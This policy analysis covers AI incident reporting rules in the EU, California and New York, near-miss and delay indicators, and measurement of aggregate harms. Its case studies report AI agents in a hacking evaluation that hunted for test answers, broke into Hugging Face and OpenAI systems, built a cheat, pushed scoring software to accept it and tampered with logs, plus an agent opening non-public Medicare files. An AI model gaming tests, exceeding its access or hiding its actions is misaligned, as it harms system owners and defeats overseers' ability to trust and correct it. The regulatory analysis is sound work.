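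Good data prevent harm only if somebody acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, examined the records for October 2021 to December 2024. It found 944,179 commercial flights in or out of the airport and 85 cases in which a helicopter and an airliner had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about 9 per 100,000 flights, or roughly one every two weeks. The records needed to calculate this rate existed before the collision, but there was no threshold at which somebody had to move the helicopters.

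### The design features that mattered

Drug companies send the FDA millions of reports because the law requires them to, even though the agency investigates the reports and can take a drug off the market. A company knows the most about its product and has the most to lose from bad news, so a voluntary system would encourage it to stay silent. Pilots would not report their own mistakes to the FAA if it could investigate and punish them in the same way. Protection works better for individuals than a legal duty to report, because an authority can hardly punish someone for keeping quiet about a mistake that nobody else saw.

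Regulators should therefore combine compulsory reporting by companies with protection for individuals who report. In AI, the developer would have the duty to report, and the protection would cover people such as an engineer who left an agent with too many permissions and noticed before it caused harm.

An independent host such as NASA or MITRE matters most where reporting is voluntary. The host also needs a way to pass its findings to someone with the power to act, since NASA can only alert the FAA to a hazard. Stein and colleagues cite research that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow.

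A shared vocabulary has to cover products as well as harms. In De's slides, the brand name Acidex can refer to products with two different active ingredients, omeprazole and ranitidine, so a report that lists only "Acidex" could be counted against the wrong drug. AI products raise the same problem more often, because a company can change the model behind a chatbot without changing its name. Reports would need the exact model version and, ideally, the date and time, which the developer could use to identify the version.

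Denominators are the hardest feature to add later. Sentinel could get them because insurers already kept records of who received which drug, and airlines can count flights because they schedule them. AI developers and hosts also have usage records, but would first have to convert them into a common format, as Sentinel's partners did.

These systems need steady funding and can take years to build. The FDA says that the seven databases it is replacing with its new platform handled about six million reports a year, on products from vaccines to pet food, and cost about $37 million a year to run. Congress ordered Sentinel in 2007, but the FDA began moving from the pilot to the full system only in September 2014, according to *Application of implementation science framework to develop and adopt regulatory science*. Fees from drug companies, which Congress renews every five years, help maintain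 it. On the same timetable, an AI regulator that got its orders in 2027 would begin moving to its full system in 2034. It could start collecting reports much sooner, since that takes little more than a form, a vocabulary and people to read the reports.

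## Reporting AI incidents and near misses

Developers of frontier models already have to report some incidents in the EU and California, and New York's reporting requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three regimes focus on serious harm. Nuclear and aviation regulators learned a lot from the small failures that come before serious harm, but AI companies mostly don't share theirs outside the company.

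### Who must report what, and how fast

In the EU, Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. The Act sets no deadline in days, but Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice does for the companies that signed the code. On 4 November 2025 the European Commission published a reporting template whose fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

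Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. They must report even if they only reasonably suspect that the model contributed. In the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, they must also send an update every four weeks while a case is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

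California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
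- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares the two state laws point by point and finds that their incident rules differ most in the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

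| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| Triggers | Disrupted infrastructure, cybersecurity breach, death, other serious harm | The four kinds above | The same four |
| Deadline | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
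| Clock starts when the developer | learns of its model's involvement | discovers the incident | determines that an incident occurred, or has facts for a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, as in California |
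| Near misses | Only as background to a serious incident | Only deception of the developer | As in California |
| Internal use | Included in the Code, but legally disputed | Included, and the report must mention it | As in California |
| First published totals | No date set | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Under these definitions, an incident can be reportable under the Code but not in California. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and three patients died, a Code signatory would have to report it within ten days. California would not require a report, because the deaths did not result from stolen weights or a loss of control, and far fewer than 50 people died.

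California's law also has a gap in its penalties. Every developer of a frontier model has to report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to, and the maximum is $1 million per violation.

As of October 2026, no authority appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. California's first totals will be anonymous and may be hard to interpret, because a total of zero could mean either that no incident met the definition or that companies failed to report the ones that did.

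### What the public databases can count

Until official figures appear, people who want to count AI incidents have to use public databases. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, which is run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors then decide whether the report describes a new incident or one already on file. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically searches news from around the world for articles about harm from AI and groups those that cover the same event. MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity of harm.

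All three depend on somebody outside the company noticing an event and publishing about it. As with reports on medicines, publicity alone can therefore raise the count. If journalists cover 4% of harmful events instead of 2%, the number of entries doubles, even though AI has done no more harm. The MIT tracker cannot be used to check the AI Incident Database, because it draws on that database and so misses the same events.

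None of the three yields a rate, because news articles contain no denominator and developers don't publish comparable figures on use.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and an editor could reasonably record it as one incident, or as several because the agents also misused accounts at other companies. Regulators should not infer trends from the number of entries. The databases are most useful to them as a collection of examples, because an official mapping the pathway to a harm can look up how similar harms came about.

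### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it did not intend to release. The agents were supposed to find and exploit software flaws, but instead looked for the test answers, which they suspected were on Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report gives the dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent exchanging messages on a shared server, and agents using the internet without permission |
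| 27 June | An alarm leads staff to a hacking test; they decide that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find an administrator-level break-in on the server, take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
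| 19 July | Another alarm goes off at OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and for four days neither knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the tool meant to detect intruders, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

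OpenAI invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). Greenblatt's summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), adds that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on the whole test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept it, and some tried to tamper with the logs.

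The investigation had a narrow scope. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in the full report of the same title, state that they worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and that, apart from the removals they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. An airline has no such control over which days crash investigators may examine. The period OpenAI chose begins after all three missed warnings and ends before its response. The investigators could explain what the agents did, but a regulator would also want to know why the company did not stop them in May or June.

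In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reports. Anthropic's cases involved three organisations and dated back to April, but the company did not disclose them until 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency. Together with the British government's test of 122 runs, these cases suggest that agents now regularly cause incidents during testing.

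### Did OpenAI have to report it?

On a plain reading of the Code, which OpenAI has signed, the company had to report the break-in to the AI Office. The break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, so its first report would have been due on 25 July.

A lawyer could still contest this. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), lists death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cyberattacks, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own. OpenAI could argue that copying some files and credentials did no serious harm to property.

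A more basic dispute is whether the Act covers tests before release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype. Those who think the Act does apply can point to Commitment 9, which covers serious incidents along the "entire model lifecycle", and to the Code's first recital, which includes development before release. The exemption in Article 2(8) also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although legislators probably had planned trials in mind rather than escaped agents.

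The Code shows what its signatories agreed to do, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so the exemption is an obstacle to enforcement. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, but much less for a test that ends up on another company's servers. The EU should amend the article so that the exemption doesn't cover such tests.

Under California's law, only the reporting trigger for deception could apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Some agents tried to deceive the scoring software and tamper with records. The law makes an exception for tests meant to produce deception, but this evaluation was designed to measure hacking, so the exception arguably does not apply. The company is the first to judge whether the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". If OpenAI decided on 20 July that it did, its report was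 due on 4 August. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

The warning signs matter more for prevention. Under the Code, companies have to report near misses only if they are connected with a serious incident, and even then the initial report can leave them out. If the initial report was due on 25 July, the first update was due on 22 August, so the AI Office might have waited 88 days to learn what OpenAI's staff saw on 26 May. If OpenAI had instead treated the compromise it found on 5 July as itself a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline would have been 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have left an authority too little time to do much. A duty to report near misses within five days would have required OpenAI to report the alarm of 27 June by 2 July, before it resumed its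 tests.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

In this case the victim did not report the incident, so the government depended on the developer to discover it and tell them. None of the three regimes would have guaranteed this. They require developers to inform their own regulators, but not the owner of the system that an agent entered. California's definition would not have covered the case unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI. Whether the Code covered it would depend on whether opening the files was a "serious" breach, and the Code does not define "serious".

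This incident also shows how misleading early totals can be. Anyone who counted June's incidents in July or August would have left out the Medicare case, because OpenAI didn't learn of it until August and no one outside the company knew about it by the end of that month.

### Two delays worth measuring

The two cases suggest a pair of indicators that an authority could calculate from the reports it receives:

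time to detection = date the developer has evidence of its model's involvement − date the intrusion began

time to notification = date the authority or the victim receives a report − date the developer has that evidence

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion began | 11 July | 18 June |
| Developer had evidence | 20 July | Some time in August |
| Victim informed | 20 July | 10 September |
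| Time to detection | 9 days | 44 to 74 days |
| Time to notification | Less than a day | 10 to 40 days |

The Medicare column gives ranges because the exact day in August when OpenAI found out is missing. If it was 1 August, detection took 44 days and notification 40. If it was 31 August, detection took 74 days and notification 10. Either way, notification took at least twice the five days that the Code allows for a serious breach.

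The starting date for detection time also needs an exact definition. In the July case, agents were already using a stranger's account at another company on 9 July. Counting from that day gives a detection time of 11 days instead of 9, and counting from the first warning in May gives 55. To match the sheet for agents, the count should start with the first unauthorised attempt on an outside system.

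An authority needs both indicators because the legal deadlines cover only notification. Suppose one company notices an intrusion after two days and reports it six days later, while another takes 60 days to notice and reports the next day. Under the Code's five-day limit, only the first company has broken its commitment, although its report arrived after 8 days and the other company's after 61. A company can also improve its notification time by investigating slowly, because the five days do not start until it knows that its model was involved. New York's rule is harder to exploit because the 72 hours also start once the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief, even if it has not reached a conclusion.

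The average time to detection is too low at first because it excludes cases that have not yet been discovered. Suppose a company's agents cause 20 intrusions in August, and the company discovers half of them after 10 days and half after 80. In mid-September it knows of only 10 intrusions and reports an average of 10 days. By December it knows of all 20, and the average is 45 days. The authority should therefore group cases by the month the intrusion began and keep revising each month's average for at least a year.

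Some intrusions are never discovered and so are missing from any average of reported cases, so the authority would still need the planted attempts from the sheet for agents.

### What AI reporting has borrowed from older systems

A duty for companies to report is the only successful design feature from medicine and aviation that all three regimes have adopted in full.

Legal protection for individuals who report exists mainly in California. Developers there may not punish employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents if they warn the state's Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and update them monthly on their warnings. Engineers outside this group must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Unlike NASA's system for pilots,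 neither law protects people from the consequences of their own mistakes. According to Morrison Foerster, the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. In Europe, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety rules asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated whistleblower channel, which the Commission has since done.

No regime has an independent body comparable to NASA to receive reports. The AI Office receives them and can also impose fines, while the American offices can pass them on to their state's Attorney General, who can sue. METR has come closest to this role, but only by invitation. After the July attack, it called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. It had already documented dozens of cases across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face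 incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The EU has started to develop a common vocabulary. A report under the Code must identify the model, describe the harm and the chain of events, and later include an analysis of the causes. California's law requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident was connected with internal use. A developer could meet these requirements without naming the model, so an official could not tell whether two reports concerned the same one. None of the regimes requires hours of use or any other denominator for calculating incident rates, although a developer could easily report how many hours its agents worked that month.

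### Would more reporting bring lawsuits or a flood?

Companies reasonably fear that a report will become evidence against them. After the July attack, Schneier (2026) asked in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and spread across the early internet. The programmer who wrote it was convicted under the same law.

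Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's data protection rules, under which reporting a data breach to an authority does not automatically lead to sanctions, but adds that it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice. Even if it does, the facts in a report can still lead an authority to investigate, and California may forward reports to the federal government.

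A simple calculation shows when a company would be better off staying silent. Let L be the cost of the claims and penalties that a report would set off, F the fine for concealing the incident, and p the chance that it comes out anyway. Reporting costs L, and silence costs p × (L + F) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if

p > L / (L + F)

With California's maximum fine of $1 million and claims of $20 million, p would have to exceed 95%. The calculation leaves out damage to a company's reputation, which may be worse after a cover-up, and assumes that a report always leads to claims. Still, it suggests that a fine of this size will not persuade a company to report an expensive incident that nobody else has noticed.

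Raising the fine would help with serious incidents. For near misses, reducing L would be better. Legislators could bar authorities from using a prompt report of a harmless event to punish the company that sent it. The FAA gives similar protection to pilots who report to NASA within ten days. Authorities would lose little, because they would probably never have heard of the event without the report. The protection should not cover actual break-ins, because the owners of the affected systems have their own claims.

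The other objection is that near misses would overwhelm the authority with reports. They would if companies had to forward every alarm from their monitoring software, but confirmed episodes are far fewer. The hypothetical developer on the sheet for agents had about 16 a month, so ten developers of that size would report about 1,920 a year. Screening them would take 960 hours at half an hour each. Suppose the authority then analysed 15% of them in depth, about the share of event reports that the American nuclear regulator analysed in 2024. At 40 hours each, that would add 11,520 hours, bringing the total to a year's work for about eight people.

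The Code already lets companies combine similar incidents in one report, which would reduce the number further. For now, authorities have more reason to worry about receiving too few reports than too many. New York could be the first to change that. The RAISE Act lets the state's new office impose additional reporting requirements, so the office could ask for reports of near misses without another law.

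## Harms that show only in aggregate

If AI tools led each of 1,000 companies to hire two fewer graduates this year, 2,000 people would miss out on a job, but no company would have an incident to report. Each company's reduction would be small, and interest rates or a weak market could explain it just as well. Other harms stay hidden because a failure that affects many users of one model looks to each of them like an ordinary mistake. Hacker and colleagues point out that such collective harms can exceed the sum of the individual ones. For example, every employer's model might mark down the same job applicants.

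To measure such a harm, an authority has to estimate what would have happened without AI. It needs a comparison group that resembles the affected people or firms in everything except exposure to AI, and such groups are hard to find.

### A thousand agents on one model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, explain why dependence on one model is dangerous even if the model rarely fails. Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI agent that fails badly in one month out of 100. If the agents run on unrelated models, about ten fail in a typical month, and the worst five months in 100 average about 17 failures. If they all run on one model, and that model causes the failures, no agents fail in 99 months and all 1,000 fail in the other. The long-run average is still ten failures a month, but the worst five months average 200.

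For a large number of agents, the average harm per agent in the worst months is

M × p / (1 − τ) + μ

where M is the harm to each agent's user when the shared model fails, p is the probability of that failure, and μ is the average harm from faults that agents don't share. τ marks where the worst months begin, here 0.95, and p must not exceed 1 − τ. With M = 1, p = 0.01 and μ = 0, the result is 0.2, or 20% of agents. The number of agents does not appear in the formula. With 100,000 agents on unrelated models, the worst months would average about 1.1% of agents, but on a shared model the figure would remain 20%.

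Nagaraj, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and Lee, of the Federal Reserve Board, present the paper as preliminary and as their own views. Their numbers are illustrative, and they call estimating real ones the central open problem. They also argue that using different models may not be enough if agents copy one another more under stress. In an experiment they cite, AI agents followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. That is reassuring, but nobody has tested whether agents copy others more in a crisis.

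### An index of dependence

Among the observable signs of danger, Nagaraj and Lee list a Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. It is the sum of the squared market shares. If three models have 50%, 30% and 20% of use in a sector, the index is

50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800

If one model had the whole market, the index would be 10,000. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen uses depend on the same model, here 38%. The shares must be those of underlying models, not products. If the products with 30% and 20% run on the same model, the index rises to 50² + 50² = 5,000.

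Existing surveys do not provide these shares. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. Many firms use several providers, so the percentages total more than 100. Squaring and adding them gives 10,250, more than a monopoly would score. An authority would need each model's share of requests or, better, of important decisions.

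The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers firms named, while the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers named. A sector may therefore depend on fewer companies for computing than for models, so an authority should calculate a separate concentration index for each.

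Financial authorities are only slightly ahead of most others in this work. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most collected data on AI adoption, usually by asking firms, but they defined AI differently and few had data on whether AI was making markets move together. Concern has grown since. The US Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that similar models could produce synchronised trading, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that European Central Bank research published the same month found that institutions can share a risk even if they use AI for different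 tasks.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, though the index treats them as unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) found that models that failed the same question agreed 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%), so consulting more models did not protect against errors.

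Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms with the same vacancy, each inviting the top quarter of applicants. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the fair comparison is with 20 human recruiters, who would also agree on many candidates. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of such exclusion, and argues that the remaining objections are not decisive. Its argument concerns decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and gives less reassurance about a fault that stops every bank's agent on the same day.

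An authority could measure overlap by giving the models used in a sector the same test items and counting shared failures. Suppose two models each fail 200 of 1,000 items. If their failures were independent, they would share about 40 (0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000). If the authority found 130, that would look like strong evidence of a common weakness.

However, the items may simply differ in difficulty. If two models each fail 80% of 200 hard items and 5% of 800 easy ones, independently of each other, they will share 128 + 2 = 130 failures on average. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that allowing for difficulty greatly reduced earlier estimates of excess agreement and sometimes reversed them. But this correction can hide a blind spot shared by all the models in a study, because the items they fail will look difficult. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when analysed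 alone, and their similarity appeared only when Jo and colleagues added models from other companies.

For a hospital with a backup model, all 130 shared failures matter, whatever their cause. The right remedy depends on the cause, since a differently trained model might help with a shared blind spot but not with questions that are hard for every model. An authority should therefore report both the raw count and the corrected one.

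It can also combine the overlap with the concentration index. Each model in the example shares 130 of its 200 failures with the other, or 65%. Suppose this holds for every pair of the three models with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and that a model always fails the same items. If one randomly chosen use fails on an item, the chance that another fails on it too is

0.38 × 1 + 0.62 × 0.65 = 0.78

If failures were independent, it would be 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2 = 0.50. The three suppliers therefore provide much less protection than three suppliers with independent failures would.

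Counting suppliers can also mislead. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and compared the part of their behaviour that the gap between price and value did not explain. Capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a developer made no significant difference. With only 21 pairs of models, the study could easily have missed a developer effect, and Kim and colleagues did find one in their larger samples.

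Similar behaviour is not always harmful. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But when every AI trader read the same misleading commentary, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in the market without AI traders. An authority should therefore test models by giving them all the same false information, as well as by asking them ordinary questions.

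To test for actual harm, which neither the index nor the overlap shows, the authority could compare organisations before and after a model update. Suppose banks using one model refuse 20% of loan applicants before the update and 26% afterwards, while refusals at similar banks using other models rise from 20% to 22%. The economy may explain two points of the six-point rise, as at the other banks, and the update may have caused the remaining four. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the update, refusal rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount.

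The authority also needs the date of the update, which banks may not know. Members of a British forum on AI in finance discussed firms' limited ability to see changes to the models they rely on, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). Developers know the date and could report it.

### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Employment statistics already exist in most countries, so an authority's main problem is separating AI's effect on hiring from everything else that affects it. The best-known attempt is a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. Its August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI 19% below that of their peers in less exposed jobs. A job is exposed if AI could do many of its tasks, as it could in programming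 or customer service. The comparison removes changes that affect all young workers equally, such as a general slowdown in hiring. The original 2025 study also allowed for shocks to individual firms, so a company shrinking for other reasons would not by itself create the gap.

The 19% is a relative figure and does not mean 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Suppose exposed and less exposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and ten move from the first group to the second. Employment is now 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although everyone still has a job. A regulator should ask for the gap, the change in each group, and the number of young people out of work.

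Remote work is a rival explanation. Many jobs exposed to AI are screen-based and can be done from home. Beginners are harder to train at a distance, so companies with remote teams may prefer experienced staff or move junior jobs abroad. Comparing young workers with older colleagues in the same jobs doesn't show which explanation is right, because young workers would do worse under either one.

It would help to compare jobs that differ in only one of the two respects. In this invented example, young people's employment was 100 in every group in 2022:

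| | Suited to remote work | Not suited to remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed to AI | 78 | 92 |
| Less exposed to AI | 88 | 102 |

In each column, jobs exposed to AI differ from the others by ten points. Suppose 80% of exposed jobs are suited to remote work and only 20% of the others are. The averages are then 80.8 and 99.2, a gap of about 18 points, of which remote work accounts for more than eight. An analyst who ignored remote work would nearly double the apparent effect of AI.

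The 2025 study repeated its analysis without jobs suited to remote work and still found a decline. That counts against remote work as the whole explanation. But the exposed jobs that remain are a narrower and perhaps unusual set, and remote work could still explain part of the gap in other jobs. Exposure also describes what AI could do in a job, not whether the employer uses it. A stronger study would link payroll records to each firm's actual use of AI and compare similar firms that adopted it at different times. Statistical offices are well placed to do this because they can collect both kinds of data and keep them confidential.

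### How a change of wording nearly doubled AI use

Such a study depends on a consistent measure of AI use. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI. Until November 2025, its question covered only AI used in producing goods or services. The Bureau then broadened the wording to cover any business function, and the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from about 10% to about 18%. A bakery whose bookkeeper already used a chatbot could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

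The broader question is probably better, since much office use of AI has little to do with production. But anyone who plots the answers to both questions as a single line will see AI use jump by 80% at the end of 2025 and may look for its effects on jobs in the following months. The old wording also counts some firms that use AI as non-users. Of every 100 firms, 90 answered no. If 8 of those 90 were using AI, and AI reduced hiring by 10%, comparing firms that answered yes with firms that answered no would show a gap of only about 9%.

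A statistical office that rewords a survey question can link the old and new figures by asking each version to a random half of its sample at the same time. If 10.5% said yes to the old question and 18% to the new one, the wording would account for the 7.5-point difference. The office could then multiply earlier figures by 18 / 10.5, or about 1.7. This adjustment becomes less reliable further back, because use in offices and in production may have grown at different speeds. An AI authority that changes the definition of an indicator should run both versions together for several months.

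### From one conversation to public opinion

Experiments show that AI can change people's minds and behaviour. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI-generated content can be as persuasive in experiments as content written by people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a 2026 preprint from AISI and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donations are important evidence because participants gave up money rather than only changing a survey answer.

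The effect of a persuasive message on a population also depends on how many people encounter it and pay attention, how long the change lasts, and whether opponents use the same tools. Suppose a conversation with a model moves support for a candidate by five percentage points among those who take part, but only 2% of voters ever have one. If the effect lasts and nothing offsets it, total support moves by 5 points × 2%, or 0.1 points. That could decide a very close election, but an analyst comparing two polls would need about 1.9 million respondents in each to distinguish it from chance. Even then, the analyst could not tell whether AI, the economy or a scandal had caused the change.

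Counting AI-generated posts would not measure their influence, because a million posts that nobody reads have less effect than one conversation with an undecided voter. Röttger and colleagues propose using user numbers. An authority could also ask each major model the same set of political questions every month and check whether the answers lean in one direction. Together, these two measures would indicate the potential for influence, but not its actual effect.

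To measure the effect, a developer could randomly assign consenting users to two versions of a model, and independent researchers could survey both groups some weeks later. Detecting a one-point difference would take about 19,000 people in each group. The experiment would only compare the two versions, so it would not show how society would look without AI. It would also miss people whose views changed because they talked to a user. It would still be better evidence than any poll, because users would be assigned to the versions at random.

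The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to public debate and elections, as Hacker and colleagues explain. A regulator needs data from both the platform and the model's developer to learn how a chatbot's answers spread through social media.

### Who should follow these effects?

There is a good case for leaving diffuse harms to statistical offices and sector regulators. They have data series that began long before AI, legal powers to collect answers, and experience in keeping those answers confidential. They also know their fields. A bank supervisor understands why loan refusals rise, and a labour statistician knows that graduates always look for work in summer. An AI authority that built its own employment survey would spend years repeating their work, probably less well. It could also attribute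 every change to the technology it supervises.

The opposing view is that each of these bodies sees only its own sector. A bank supervisor, a hospital inspector and an employment office might each notice a small rise in wrongful refusals without knowing that all three rises came from the same model update. The Financial Stability Board found that authorities often rely on broader data, such as operational incident reports, in which it can be hard to identify what AI caused. Most sector regulators also cannot require a developer to disclose when it changed a model or how much each sector uses it. For reasons like these, Hacker and colleagues call for closer coordination between regulatory regimes.

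The most sensible division is for the bodies that already measure outcomes to keep doing so, and for the AI authority to be responsible for data on exposure. The authority would keep a register of model versions and update dates, collect usage data by sector and region in common units, and supply both to the other bodies, so that several regulators could check their own figures against the same model update. It would also run the tests for shared failures, because no sector regulator has a reason to test every major model.

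Manipulation fits this division less well, because no statistical office routinely measures how conversations with AI change political opinions, and many people would worry if a government body did. The AI authority has a reason to take responsibility, since harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code of Practice specifies. It should pay independent researchers to run the studies and to publish their methods before the results are known, so that neither the government nor a developer can choose which findings to release.

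## Staff, access and powers to act on a warning

To act on a bad test result, a string of incident reports or an odd jump in usage figures, a regulator needs legal power over the developer and staff who can tell a real danger from a faulty measurement. Since 2 August 2026, the EU has had the legal power to pursue a suspicion through to a fine.

### Five articles, from alert to fine

Five articles of the AI Act govern how regulators act on a warning: Article 90 covers alerts, Article 91 information requests, Article 92 evaluations, Article 93 corrective measures and Article 101 fines.

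| Article | What it allows | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel sends the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert | Reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information from a developer | A need for the information in order to assess compliance |
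| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model | Too little information from Article 91 requests, or a systemic risk to investigate; in both cases, consultation of the AI Board |
| 93 | The Commission requests safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | For safeguards against a systemic risk, an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
| 101 | The Commission fines the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, and a chance for the developer to respond |

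The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, most of them academics, who serve renewable two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The AI Board is made up of representatives of the member states.

The office can request information without waiting for an alert, and the Commission can fine a company that ignores the request even if nobody has tested its model. However, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 gave rise to the concern. The number of models the office can evaluate therefore limits how often the Commission can request safeguards.

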